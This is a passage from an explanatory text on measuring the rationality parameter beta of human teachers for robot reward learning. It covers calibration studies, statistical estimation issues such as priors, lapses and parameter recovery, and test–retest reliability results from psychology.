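They also tried the procedure on seven people aged 21 to 58, in the same grid world of coloured tiles. Each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, or 50 pieces of feedback. The screen showed how many points each colour was worth per time step. Reaching the goal in the corner earned another 250 points, and a route could last at most 25 steps.

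The researchers made demonstrations hard on purpose. Participants steered with the arrow keys while the game ran at six steps a second, and if they pressed nothing, the marker kept moving in its last direction. Comparisons were easy because participants saw both routes traced on a map, with a count of the steps spent on each colour, and had no time limit. Participants could practise both tasks as much as they liked beforehand.

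For each of seven people, the researchers held out one of five reward functions at a time and fitted β to the person's feedback on the other four. They then inferred the held-out reward from the person's feedback on it, once with the fitted β and once with the default of 1. This gave 35 trials.

| What the robot learned from | p-value for fitted β against a β of 1 |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.02 |
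| Comparisons | 0.34 |
| Whichever type the robot chose to ask for | 0.0001 |

The fitted β did better than the default for demonstrations, and much better when the robot chose between demonstrations and comparisons. There was no clear difference for comparisons alone. Participants made them almost perfectly, so the default only underestimated their β, which does little harm.

The p-values overstate the strength of the evidence because the 35 trials came from only seven people and are not independent. Each person's trials share her skill and most of her calibration data. A more cautious analysis would average each person's five trials and compare the seven pairs of averages. If the fitted β had done better for all seven people, a simple sign test would give a p-value of 0.016. That would still be respectable evidence that fitting helps in this game, but much weaker than a p-value of 0.0001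 implies.

The default β of 1 was also a somewhat arbitrary baseline. If the researchers had expressed the same rewards in numbers ten times as large, a β of 1 would have implied that everyone was ten times as rational, and the fitted β would probably have outperformed it by more. With smaller numbers, the default might have done nearly as well. The study shows that a measured β can outperform an arbitrary one when people are clumsy at one of the tasks, but it doesn't show how large the benefit would be over a carefully chosen default.

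Seven people are too few to show how widely β varies from person to person. Everyone gave all 25 demonstrations before any comparisons, so the order may explain part of the difference between the two types of feedback. The fifth reward, like the other four, was a list of points on a screen. The study therefore tested whether β carries over from one set of instructions to another within a single sitting, which is easier than inferring what somebody privately wants.

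### Whether a stated reward becomes the person's own

Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of calibration assumes a researcher can "incept" a reward function into someone's head. They add that the calibration has worked in a driving simulator but may be difficult elsewhere.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how well people learn a reward function they are taught. Participants learned the rules of a delivery game by driving a van around practice maps, each designed to teach one or two rules. The van loses a point for each move, gains one for a coin, gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Participants then said which of two short paths, usually three moves long, they preferred. Afterwards, they answered a questionnaire about the rules.

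Many participants had not learned the reward well enough for the researchers' purposes. The researchers discarded the data of 19 of 49 people in one experiment and 33 of 60 in another. They removed anyone who scored below 3.5 out of 6 on the questionnaire or had ever preferred a path that ended in a sheep to one that didn't. Some of these people may have understood the rules but stopped paying attention. Either way, a β fitted to their choices would have described someone who wasn't pursuing the reward in the formula.

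Ghosal's participants had an easier time because the point values stayed on the screen and they could ask questions before they started. That is a good reason to keep the reward in view during calibration. It is less clear that researchers should copy the exclusions. A person with a low β will sometimes choose the sheep, so excluding everyone who does removes some of the noise that β is supposed to measure. A robot with only one owner also can't exclude her and learn from someone else.

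There is a subtler problem with the people who passed the test. They know what a coin is worth, but that doesn't determine how they judge a path. On one path, the van might pick up a coin while driving away from the destination, and on another it might collect nothing but get closer. The first path has the higher total so far, but the second has the lower regret, which here means that it gives up less of the best score the van could still have achieved.

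Ten people who had learned the rules but received no advice on how to judge paths chose the path with the higher total 53.7% of the time and the path with the lower regret 68.8% of the time. Using the reward that the participants had been taught, a researcher who assumed that people add up points would have thought they were close to guessing, while one who assumed that they look ahead would have found a clear pattern.

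Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also changed these figures without changing the reward. When they trained another ten people to go by the total, agreement with the total rose to 75.5%. In a separate experiment with nine people per group, they changed only the wording of the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and agreement with the total rose from 54.8% to 65.2%. A β fitted to totals would presumably have risen too, even though nobody had become more rational.

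The researchers also asked the trained groups how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). People trained to go by the total averaged 4.2, and people trained to look ahead averaged 6.3. These figures are rough because each group had ten people, but they suggest that people start the task with their own idea of a good path and follow instructions more willingly when the instructions match it.

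Part of this problem is avoidable. If two paths start in the same place, both run to the end of the game and involve no chance events, the path with the higher total reward also has the lower regret. Researchers who build a calibration task from such paths therefore don't have to guess whether people are judging total reward or regret. Short clips, such as those Christiano and his co-authors showed their contractors, don't have this advantage.

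Both studies paid participants for their time, not their points, so how much a point mattered depended on the person. The β from such a task is a β per point, and it mixes how consistent someone is with how much they mind losing points in a game. Two teachers might be equally careful when they show a robot how to carry coffee, but one enjoyed the calibration game and got a β of 3, while the other found it dull and got a β of 1. If the robot relies on those numbers, it will give the second teacher's advice about coffee a third of the weight it gives the first's, even though the difference came from their interest in the game.

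## Fitting the parameter and testing whether it can be recovered

The researcher's estimate of β may be wrong even if the teacher pursues exactly the reward on her screen, because it is based on a limited number of choices. The size of the error depends on how many choices she makes and how hard they are.

Take a calibration task in which she makes n choices between two options, and one option is always better by d. She picks the better one with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−βd)). If she gets k choices right, the log-likelihood is

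k·log(p) + (n − k)·log(1 − p)

The fitted β is the one that makes p equal to her actual success rate, k/n. How precisely her choices determine it depends on how sharply the log-likelihood bends at its peak. Statisticians call this the information, and here it is

I = n·d²·p(1 − p)

The standard error of β is about 1/√I. A larger d increases the d² factor in I, but it also makes the choices easier, which shrinks the p(1 − p) factor towards zero. The standard error is smallest relative to β when βd is about 2.4, where the teacher picks the better option 92% of the time. The relative standard error is then about 1.5/√n.

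| βd | Right choices per 100 | Choices needed for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92 | 230 |
| 5 | 99 | 600 |

At four seconds per comparison, roughly the pace of Christiano's contractors, a teacher can make 230 choices in about 15 minutes. A standard error of 20% requires only 57 choices.

The best d depends on β, which the researcher doesn't yet know. If she expects a β of 1, she will set d to 2.4. If β is really 3, the teacher will then hardly ever make a mistake, and she will need about 2,600 choices to get a 10% standard error. If she expects 3 and the truth is 1, she will need only about 730. So it is safer to make the comparisons too hard than too easy, and better still to mix several levels of difficulty or adjust the difficulty during the session.

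### What 20 choices can show

Ghosal and colleagues estimated each person's β for comparisons from just 20 choices. Suppose a teacher makes 20 choices with d = 1 and gets 16 right. Her estimated β is the natural logarithm of 16/4, or 1.39. But the 95% interval for her true success rate runs from 58% to 92%, so her β could be anywhere from roughly 0.34 to 2.4, a sevenfold range.

A more reliable teacher causes a different problem. With a β of 3, she gets all 20 choices right 38% of the time. Raising β then always makes her choices more probable, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite, and the software stops at whatever upper limit the researcher has set. She makes one mistake another 38% of the time, which gives an estimate of 2.9, and two mistakes 18% of the time, which gives 2.2. No set of 20 such choices can give an estimate between 2.9 and infinity.

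Infinity is the worst value to give a robot, because the robot would then treat every later answer as final.

### Priors and group estimates

A prior keeps the estimate finite. Suppose the researcher starts with an exponential prior, under which larger values of β are steadily less probable, and picks the β that is most probable after seeing the choices. The results for 20 choices with d = 1 depend on the mean of the prior:

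| Mean of the prior | Estimate after 16 right | Estimate after 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | 1.4 | Infinite |
| 10 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

The prior makes little difference for the teacher who made four mistakes, but it largely determines the estimate for the teacher who made none.

A hierarchical model learns the prior from a group of people who did the same task. To a good approximation, it replaces each person's estimate with a weighted average:

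w × (her own estimate) + (1 − w) × (the group's average)

The weight w is V/(V + s²), where V is the variance of the true β values across people and s is the standard error of the teacher's own estimate. Suppose the group averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The teacher who got 16 out of 20 right has a standard error of 0.56, so w is 0.44 and her estimate moves from 1.39 to 1.73. If she had got 160 out of 200 right, it would have moved only to 1.45. This pull towards the average is called shrinkage, and when every teacher's standard error is 0.56, it reduces the typical error across the group from 0.56 to 0.37.

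*Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* found that, in a task where the better option changes without warning, estimates that used a prior learned from the group were far more reliable than maximum-likelihood estimates. This was true both for real participants and for data simulated from the fitted models.

But shrinkage also hides differences between people. In the same group, a hasty teacher with a true β of 1 would come out at about 1.5 after 20 choices, and a careful one with a true β of 3 at about 2.2. A robot that uses these estimates will trust the hasty teacher too much, and may favour the wrong option when the two disagree. If the careful teacher picks A once and the hasty one picks B twice, the true values favour A by 3 to 2, but the shrunken values favour B by 3 to 2.2.

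A psychologist who wants the smallest average error across 100 participants should accept this trade-off, but a robot that has to decide between two particular teachers would do better to collect more choices from each.

### Lapses

Suppose a teacher has a β of 3 when she is paying attention, but presses a button at random on 5% of comparisons. The β that a researcher fits to her choices will depend on how easy the comparisons are:

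| Difference in reward (d) | Fitted β, given unlimited choices |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 |

When the comparisons are easy, nearly all her errors are lapses. Under the softmax rule, such errors should almost never happen, so the rule can fit them only with a much lower β.

The obvious remedy is to add a lapse rate e to the model, so that the probability of choosing A is

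(1 − e) × (the softmax probability) + e/2

Christiano and his co-authors did this with e fixed at 10%. Estimating e as well as β requires comparisons of varying difficulty. If d is always the same, a success rate of 92% fits a teacher who never lapses and has a βd of about 2.4 just as well as a teacher with an infinite β who lapses 16% of the time. Very easy comparisons would distinguish the two, because only the second teacher would keep making mistakes on them.

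Guo, Roelofs and Figner (2025), in *Improving Parameter Recovery in Computational Models*, tested the lapse model against a different remedy. They simulated 200 people in each of two tasks, replaced some choices with coin flips, and correlated the fitted values with the true ones. In the money task, people made 60 choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, with all amounts and delays on the screen. In the learning task, they had to learn by trial and error when to press a button and when to hold back.

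The alternative remedy changes the penalty for improbable choices. Ordinary maximum likelihood charges each choice the negative logarithm of its probability. A choice with a probability of one half costs 0.7, one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 costs 6.9, and there is no upper limit. A single inexplicable choice can therefore drag β down a long way. The t-log function replaces log(y) with

(y^(1−t) − 1) / (1 − t)

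If t is 0.7, no choice can cost more than 3.3.

| Task | Random choices | Maximum likelihood | Lapse model | t-log, t = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0% | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Money | 5% | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Money | 25% | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Learning | 0% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Learning | 5% | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Learning | 25% | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

*Correlation between true and fitted β*

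In the money task, replacing three of the 60 choices with random ones halved the correlation for β. It barely changed the correlation for the discount rate, which measures how much people mind waiting. That correlation was 0.70 without random choices and 0.71 with them. Random choices hurt the recovery of β in particular because β is the parameter that accounts for unexplained choices.

The lapse model did poorly in the money task even when the true lapse rate was zero. It estimated a rate of 8%, presumably because 60 choices are too few to tell whether an error came from a low β or a lapse.

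The t-log function biases the estimates upward, which correlations don't reveal, so it looks like a clearer improvement than it is. For a choice between two options, algebra shows that the estimate is β/t, even with unlimited data and no lapses. With t = 0.7, everyone's β comes out 43% too high. Multiplying everyone's β by the same number doesn't change the correlation, so the bias wouldn't matter to a psychologist comparing people. It does matter for a robot, which uses the value itself, and overestimating β is usually more harmful than underestimating it. Multiplying the estimate by 0.7 removes the bias when there are no lapses.

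Real lapses probably also come in spells, as a teacher gets bored and then recovers. Guo and colleagues tried a model that estimates from previous choices whether a person is engaged. With 5% random choices in the money task, its correlation for β was only 0.34. But they had scattered the random choices evenly over the session, so there were no spells for the model to detect. It might do better with a teacher whose lapses do come in spells.

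Whichever method the researcher uses, the robot's model of the teacher also has to include her lapses. A β that excludes them describes only how she chooses when she is paying attention. If the robot uses that β in a plain softmax rule, it will treat her next random button press as strong evidence about what she wants.

### Separating β from the learning rate

In most psychological experiments, the researcher also has to estimate how fast the participant learns. This makes β harder to estimate, because a slow learner who follows her values closely can behave much like a fast learner who follows them loosely.

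Suppose two slot-machine players start with both machines valued at zero. One has a learning rate α of 0.1 and a β of 10, and the other has an α of 0.2 and a β of 5. Both play the same machine repeatedly, and each payout is worth 1. The table gives the log-odds that they choose this machine again, with the probability in brackets.

| Outcomes so far | α = 0.1, β = 10 | α = 0.2, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
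| 1 payout | 1.0 (73%) | 1.0 (73%) |
| 2 payouts | 1.9 (87%) | 1.8 (86%) |
| 3 payouts | 2.7 (94%) | 2.4 (92%) |
| 10 payouts | 6.5 (99.9%) | 4.5 (98.9%) |
| 10 payouts, then 5 misses | 3.8 (98%) | 1.5 (81%) |

After one payout the log-odds are αβ, which is 1 for both players. The two players' log-odds remain close for the next few payouts. If the researcher saw only choices made after three payouts, she would need about 1,300 of them before the evidence typically favoured the right player by 20 to 1.

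Longer runs help because, after many payouts, the machine's value approaches 1 whatever the learning rate, and the log-odds approach β. But by then both players nearly always choose that machine, so informative mistakes are rare. A reversal, in which the good machine stops paying, is more useful because the fast learner soon begins to doubt the machine while the slow learner keeps playing it. About 22 choices after five misses would give the same 20 to 1 evidence.

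If the data contain only short runs, it may be more honest to report only the product αβ, which measures how far the first payout moves the player's choices. The choices determine the product well even when they constrain α and β only weakly as separate parameters. But a robot can't use the product in place of β, because once a teacher has settled on what the options are worth, her choices depend on β alone.

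Another solution is to fix the learning rate. *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* used a task with fully predictable outcomes, in which α and β traded off so strongly that the models could not estimate them independently. The researchers set α to 0.06 for everyone, and repeated their model comparison with six values of α between 0.01 and 0.20. When they simulated choices from the fitted model and refitted it, the correlations between the original and recovered parameters were all above 0.99. But the simulated people also had an α of 0.06, so this test could not show whether that value was right for the real participants. If they had learned at half that rate, their β values might have been about twice as high, and the correlations would have looked just as good.

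### Adding response times

A choice between two options provides at most one bit of information. The response time can add more, because people tend to hesitate when the options are close in value. *Joint modeling of reaction times and choice improves parameter identifiability* (Ballard and McClure, 2019) showed that a range of parameter values can fit the choices in a learning task about equally well, and that including response times narrows the range. *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates* (Shahar, Hauser and colleagues, 2019) found that estimates from choices alone had low reliability in a popular planning task, and proposed including response times.

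Both build on the idea that people accumulate evidence before they choose. In a simple version, the evidence for A over B drifts at a rate of v times the difference in value, with random noise, until it reaches a threshold a on one side or the other. If we measure the evidence in units that set the noise to 1, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av × difference))

This is the softmax rule with β = 2av. β combines how clearly the teacher perceives the difference (v) with how much evidence she waits for (a). A teacher with a threshold of 1.5 and a drift of 1 has a β of 3, and so does one with a threshold of 0.75 and a drift of 2. They make the same proportion of mistakes, but the second decides four times as fast. Hurrying either teacher will probably lower her threshold and therefore her β.

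Response times could be especially helpful for the teacher who gets all 20 comparisons right. Her choices set no upper limit on β, but if she slows down on the closer pairs, the researcher can estimate how strongly the difference in reward affects her. The times would need careful interpretation in a task like Christiano's, where people spend much of each comparison watching the clips. The researcher also has to assume a model of how long people take to decide, and if that model is wrong, using the times could make the estimate worse.

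### The recovery test

A researcher can find most of these problems before recruiting anyone, by running a parameter recovery test. For a calibration task, the advice of Wilson and Collins comes to this:

1. Choose values of β that cover the plausible range. For a new task, make the range as wide as possible.
2. Simulate teachers with these values, using the same questions and the same number of choices as in the real session.
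3. Fit the simulated choices with the code that will fit the real ones.
4. Plot the fitted values against the true ones. Look for bias as well as scatter, and for ranges of β in which the fit breaks down.
5. If the model has several parameters, check whether errors in one go with errors in another.
6. After the real session, check that the fitted values lie in the range where recovery worked.

If recovery fails, the experiment may have too little data, the code may have a bug (which the paper says is fairly likely), or the optimiser may have missed the maximum likelihood. The log-likelihood has a single peak when the rewards are known and β is the only parameter, but it can have several in models with learning. Wilson and Collins therefore recommend starting the search from many random points and keeping the best result.

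In their slot-machine example, Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 players making 1,000 choices each and found fairly good agreement between the true and fitted parameter values. Both β and α were harder to recover when β was very low or very high. When β is very high, increasing it further hardly changes what a player does. When β is very low, her choices barely depend on the values she has learned for the machines, so they contain little evidence about how she learned those values.

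*Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* reports good recovery of β and two learning rates from far fewer choices, a single simulated block of 60, except when β was very low. The simulated values of β ranged from 1 to 36. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* rates the recovery of most of its parameters as excellent. In *A learning mechanism shaping risk preferences*, the trade-off between learning rate and β was weak, with a correlation of −0.24 between the recovered values. The paper describes its recovery as good, but the lower limit it gives for the recovery correlations is 0.55, which would leave about 70% of the variation in the recovered values unexplained.

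Sixty choices can be enough for recovery, even though a 10% standard error takes 230 under the best conditions, because researchers usually judge recovery by the correlation between the fitted and true values. That correlation depends on how widely the true values vary. Suppose the fitted values miss the true ones by 5 on average, in either direction. If the true values are spread evenly between 1 and 36, the correlation is still about 0.9. If they have a standard deviation of only 2, it falls to about 0.4, although the errors are the same size. The size of the error is what matters for a robot, so a recovery test for a teacher should report how far the estimates fall from the truth, separately for low and high values of β.

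### When the person does not follow the model

A successful recovery test is no evidence that real people follow the researcher's model. Habit is a common reason why they don't, and leaving it out of the model can make someone look more or less rational than she is, depending on the task. Suppose a player has a β of 3 and knows that one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%. The difference in value is 0.6, so the log-odds of her choosing the better machine would be 1.8 without habit. But she also tends to repeat her last choice, which adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever machine she played last. That is usually the better machine, so she chooses it even more often, and a researcher who leaves out habit will find a β of about 4.1. If the better machine changed at random before every choice and she knew which one it was, habit would make her more likely to choose the worse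 machine as often as the better one, and the fitted β would be about 2.5.

Adding habit to the model can avoid this problem while keeping β recoverable. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* included a term for repeating earlier choices and found correlations of 0.75 to 0.98 between the true and recovered values of all parameters.

Wilson and Collins show something similar for a preference for the left or right button. They simulated players with this preference over ten blocks of 50 choices, then fitted one model that included the preference and one that did not. Including it greatly improved the recovery of both α and β. Their experiment suggests a more demanding test for calibration, in which researchers simulate teachers who have a habit, a side preference or occasional lapses, fit the plain softmax rule, and see how much the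 estimate of β changes.

A good fit to real choices isn't enough either. Wilson and Collins give an example with two artificial learners. One sees a picture before each choice and learns which action is right for which picture. The other ignores the pictures and learns only which action gives the most reward overall. When they fitted the first learner's model to both, it predicted the second learner's choices better than the first's, because the second learner was less noisy. They found the mismatch by simulating the fitted model, which learned the task much better than the second learner had.

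A similar check is easy for a calibration task. A teacher with a β of 1.39 should pick the better option 67% of the time when the difference is half a unit, 80% when it is one unit and 94% when it is two. If she scores 80% at all three levels, the softmax rule with this reward does not describe her. She might be judging the options by something else that agrees with the reward 80% of the time. Fitting β to all her choices together would still give an ordinary value.

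### Teachers who are still learning

The model is particularly likely to fail on a teacher's first answers. Suppose she cannot yet tell good golf swings from bad ones and answers her first 50 comparisons at random, then answers the rest with a β of 3. If the two swings always differ by one unit and the researcher fits a single β to all her answers, the estimate is about 1.0 after 100 comparisons, 2.3 after 500 and 2.6 after 1,000. The researcher could discard the early answers or let her practise first, as Ghosal's participants did.

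This is harder when the robot is trying to infer a reward that nobody has specified, because it can't tell when she has finished learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines what an observer can infer from the learner's choices without seeing the rewards she receives. The paper proves very different results for two kinds of learner.

The first kind is a no-regret learner. Her choices may be poor at the start, but her average shortfall compared with always choosing the best option approaches zero. The observer can do nearly as well as she does by always copying her last choice. But no method can reliably infer how much better the best option is than the others. A learner who always picks the first option has no regret whether that option is the only good one or all the options are equally good. Her choices are the same in both cases, so the observer can't distinguish them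 by watching longer.

The second kind follows the softmax rule, using estimates of reward that approach the truth over time. She keeps choosing worse options occasionally, and more often when they are nearly as good. The observer can therefore infer the size of the differences from how often she chooses each option. With two options, the inferred difference is

(1/β) × log(times she chose A / times she chose B)

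The paper proves that the average error of this method approaches zero, provided the learner's errors shrink fast enough and the learner doesn't choose any option too rarely. The guarantee is weaker when the learner hardly ever chooses some option. A researcher estimating β faces the same limitation, because the choices of a teacher who makes no mistakes set no upper limit on β.

The method assumes β is known, and an error in β rescales all the inferred differences. It also weights early and late choices equally, so the effect of the learner's early confusion on the average shrinks only gradually. The guarantee applies in the long run, and a person who teaches a robot for an afternoon may stop before it applies.

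A calibration task can't easily supply the missing β for such a teacher. It shows her the value of every option, so she has nothing to learn about what she wants. The fitted β describes how she chooses once she knows what she wants, but her first answers about her own golf swings also depend on how quickly she learns this.

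## Measuring the same person twice

A robot may rely for weeks on a β that a researcher measured in one afternoon. This works only if the teacher's β next month is close to her β today. Researchers check this with a retest study, in which the same people do the same task twice, days or weeks apart, usually with new pictures or symbols so that they can't rely on remembering which option was best. The researchers then fit β to each session and compare each person's two estimates.

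The usual summary is the ICC, the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from stable differences between people. It describes a group, but we can convert it into a range for one person. If S is the standard deviation of the estimates across people, and the group's average stays the same, then for 95% of people the two estimates will differ by less than

1.96 · S · √(2(1 − ICC))

Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, simulated players of a slot-machine task, using a distribution of β based on real players. It had a mean of 5.25 and a standard deviation of 2.18. With that spread, the formula gives these limits:

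| ICC | 95% limit on the difference between two sessions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 0.75 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 |

With an ICC of 0.5, a teacher could get a β of 3.1 one week and 7.4 the next without being unusual. If two options differ in value by 0.3, she would pick the better one 72% of the time at the lower β and 90% of the time at the higher one. Even with an ICC of 0.9, which psychologists call excellent, she could get 4.3 and then 6.2.

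The researcher can also use the ICC to judge how far to trust an extreme result. If a teacher's first estimate is 9 and the ICC is 0.5, the best guess for her second estimate is halfway between 9 and the group's average, or about 7.1.

A high ICC doesn't guarantee small differences between a person's two estimates because, like the correlation in a recovery test, it depends on how varied the group is. Suppose a study finds an ICC of 0.5, and a researcher repeats it with the same measurement error in a group whose true β values are twice as spread out. The ICC rises to 0.8, but a person's two estimates can still differ by 4.3. Anyone who wants to use β for a particular teacher therefore needs to know the size of these differences as well as the ICC.

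### Retests in learning tasks

Most retest studies use tasks in which people learn the value of each option by trial and error. In *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023) tested 50 people twice, two weeks apart. In one task, participants made 200 choices among four slot machines whose chances of winning and losing drifted over time.

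Their model has two sensitivities instead of β, one to wins and one to losses, which multiply each outcome before the player learns from it. If the player starts with all values at zero and has a single sensitivity, this is the same as multiplying the learned values by β, so sensitivity is a close equivalent.

Schaaf and colleagues tested people twice, five weeks apart. One group of 69 people made 160 choices between pairs of slot machines. Another group of 47 made 250 choices in a reversal task, in which the better option changes without warning. The table shows the ICCs from hierarchical models that treated the two sessions separately.

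| Study and task | β or sensitivity | Learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| Mkrtchian and colleagues, four slot machines | 0.52 (wins), 0.45 (losses) | 0.60 (wins), 0.63 (losses) |
| Schaaf and colleagues, two slot machines | 0.42 | 0.22 (wins), 0.22 (losses) |
| Schaaf and colleagues, reversal task | 0.61 | About 0 (wins), 0.56 (losses) |

An ICC of 0.42 corresponds to a limit of 4.6 in the earlier example. Schaaf's participants were not erratic in general, since their scores on five personality scales had ICCs between 0.67 and 0.93.

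Reliability varies widely across other studies of learning tasks, and much of the variation depends on how the researchers fitted the model. In *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts*, 40 people did a reversal task twice, a week apart. According to Schaaf and colleagues, the reliability of β in that study ranged from −0.03 to 0.64, depending on the fitting method. The best-fitting model used sensitivities instead of β, and the reliability of these sensitivities was fair to excellent when the model was fitted with a prior learned from the group.

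Williams, FitzGibbon and colleagues (2025), in *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour*, repeated that analysis with 150 people tested twice, about 12 days apart. Reliability was poor with maximum likelihood. With a prior learned from the group, the ICCs for the sensitivities were good to excellent, which on their scale means at least 0.6. But they had excluded 58 people who performed no better than chance in at least one session. That removes anyone who did well in the first session and gave up in the second, the very people about whom an old estimate of β would mislead a robot.

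The largest study, *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* (Neuser, Kühnel and colleagues, 2023), found lower reliability. In it, 384 people played a phone game in which they chose between two medicines. Each person completed between 10 and 31 runs of 150 choices, at least two hours apart. The ICCs for parameters such as reward sensitivity and learning rate were between 0.22 and 0.53. With a sample this large, these low values are unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers estimated the parameters by maximum likelihood, which also gave the lowest figures in the other studies, so a better method of estimating them might have found more stability.

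Small samples make the other figures imprecise. For the win sensitivity in Mkrtchian's study, the 95% interval around the ICC of 0.52 runs from 0.26 to 0.70. In the earlier example, the limit on the difference between sessions could then be anywhere from 3.3 to 5.2.

Williams and colleagues used simulations based on their own data to find how many people a study needs. They wanted the estimated share of variation due to differences between people to settle within five percentage points of the true value. For a typical model parameter, this took 68 people at 80% confidence and 124 at 95%. Adding noise to the second session raised the number needed, often beyond the 300 people they simulated. Only Williams's and Neuser's studies clearly have enough people by this standard.

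### Noisy estimates or changed people

A low ICC may reflect noisy measurement or a real change in people's β between sessions. Collecting more choices per session would reduce only the noise.

Schaaf and colleagues used simulation to separate noise from change. They created 100 artificial players whose parameters never changed, had each do the task twice, and fitted the results the same way as the real data.

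| Task and fitting method | ICC of β, real players | ICC of β, unchanging players |
|---|---|---|
| Slot machines, maximum likelihood | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Slot machines, hierarchical model | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Reversal task, maximum likelihood | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Reversal task, hierarchical model | 0.61 | 0.90 |

In simulations with the hierarchical model, perfectly stable players produced ICCs of 0.81 and 0.90. The real ICCs are clearly lower, even after allowing for the small samples. Dividing each real ICC by the simulated one gives a rough correction, which suggests that β measured without error would have an ICC of about 0.5 for the slot machines and 0.7 for the reversal task.

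Unlike the simulated players, real people don't follow the model exactly. Schaaf and colleagues suggest that participants may have changed their strategy, for example by learning for a while and then sticking with one machine. Fitting a model with a single learning rate and a single β to such a person would give different estimates depending on when she stopped learning. The gap between the columns therefore shows that something about the players changed, though not necessarily β.

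*Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* offers another way to separate noise from change, using accuracy instead of β. In the second session, people's accuracy on odd-numbered choices correlated at 0.84 with their accuracy on even-numbered ones. Their overall accuracy correlated at only 0.41 between the two sessions, which were a week apart. So the task measured how well someone was doing that day much better than it predicted how well she would do a week later. Part of the gap may be luck, because the odd and even choices came from the same run of payouts, while the two sessions had different runs.

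### Choices between described options

β was far more repeatable when people could read what each option offered. Schurr, Reznik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, gave 90 people a set of seven tasks every week for 12 weeks. In one task, participants chose between a safe lottery ticket with two moderate prizes and a risky one with a very large and a very small prize. In another, they chose between a small sum now and a larger sum later. The ICC for β was 0.90 for the lotteries and 0.91 for the delayed sums.

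The same study included a slot-machine task. In the model for that task, the weight on the estimated difference in value plays the same role as β, and its ICC was only 0.49. Largely the same people did both tasks over the same 12 weeks, so the sample and the interval can't easily explain the lower ICC.

Mkrtchian and colleagues found a similar contrast. Their participants also did a gambling task, choosing between a sure amount and a 50–50 gamble with both outcomes shown on the screen. The ICC for β in this task was 0.80, compared with 0.52 and 0.45 for the sensitivities in the slot-machine task.

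There are good reasons to expect this. When the values are on the screen, the researcher doesn't have to estimate a learning rate, so β can't trade off against it. Participants don't have to explore, and runs of lucky or unlucky payouts can't make one session different from the next. Participants also have less to learn about the task. Mkrtchian and colleagues suggest that people in their first session with the slot machines were still working out how the task worked and had not settled on a strategy.

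The questions in the gambling task were also better. An initial 90 choices located each person's indifference point, where the gamble and the sure amount were equally attractive. The researchers then fitted the model to 120 further choices centred on that point, so most were hard enough to be informative.

A less reassuring explanation is that these β values also depend on attitudes to risk, which have nothing to do with consistency. Models of risky choice often represent these attitudes by raising a sum of money to a power that differs from person to person. If the power is 1, the values of £100 and £64 differ by 36. If it is 0.5, they differ by 10 − 8 = 2. Two people with these powers who choose between the sums equally consistently will have β values that differ by a factor of 18. Attitudes to risk are stable (their ICC in Schurr's lottery task was 0.95), so they could make β look stable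 too. A calibration task that gives everyone the same point values wouldn't have this source of stability.

The statistical model also contributed to Schurr's figures. Each weekly session contained 27 choices about delays and at most 30 lottery choices. Even under the best conditions, 27 choices leave a standard error of nearly 30% in β, and the researchers also had to estimate how much people minded waiting. Estimates this noisy can't have an ICC of 0.9 without the model's contribution.

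The help came from a hierarchical model that assumed each person's weekly values varied around her own average. Fitting this model pulls each week's estimate towards the same person's estimates for other weeks. Suppose the unadjusted estimates have an ICC of 0.5 and the model moves each one two thirds of the way towards the person's own average. The variance within people then falls to a ninth, and the ICC rises to 0.9.

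Schurr and colleagues also fitted a simpler model that treated every session as if it came from a different person. The ICC fell for every parameter, and for most it was below 0.5. When they simulated people whose parameters never changed, the full model gave ICCs close to 1, which supports their conclusion that people's behaviour with the slot machines really did vary from week to week. But the 0.9 for lotteries describes estimates that draw on 12 weeks of data, which a robot with one afternoon's calibration doesn't have.

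Mkrtchian's 0.80 is therefore better evidence for a robot than Schurr's 0.90, because Mkrtchian and colleagues fitted the two sessions separately. The 0.80 may still be somewhat high. They mention earlier gambling studies in which β correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.6 between sessions, and suggest that differences in task design and models may explain the gap.

A calibration task that keeps the reward on the screen resembles the gambling task more than the slot-machine task. If it also has around 100 well-chosen questions, an ICC of 0.8 seems achievable. In the example at the start of this section, two sessions would then differ by up to 2.7.

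### Practice

Practice can change β quickly. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues, 2025), 103 people played a game in which cartoon robots pass through a scanner. For each type of robot, players had to learn from the points they won or lost whether to press a key or do nothing. They played on the first day and again 3, 14 and 28 days later.

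Average sensitivity to both rewards and punishments almost tripled between the first and second sessions, then levelled off. Accuracy rose from 85% to nearly perfect.

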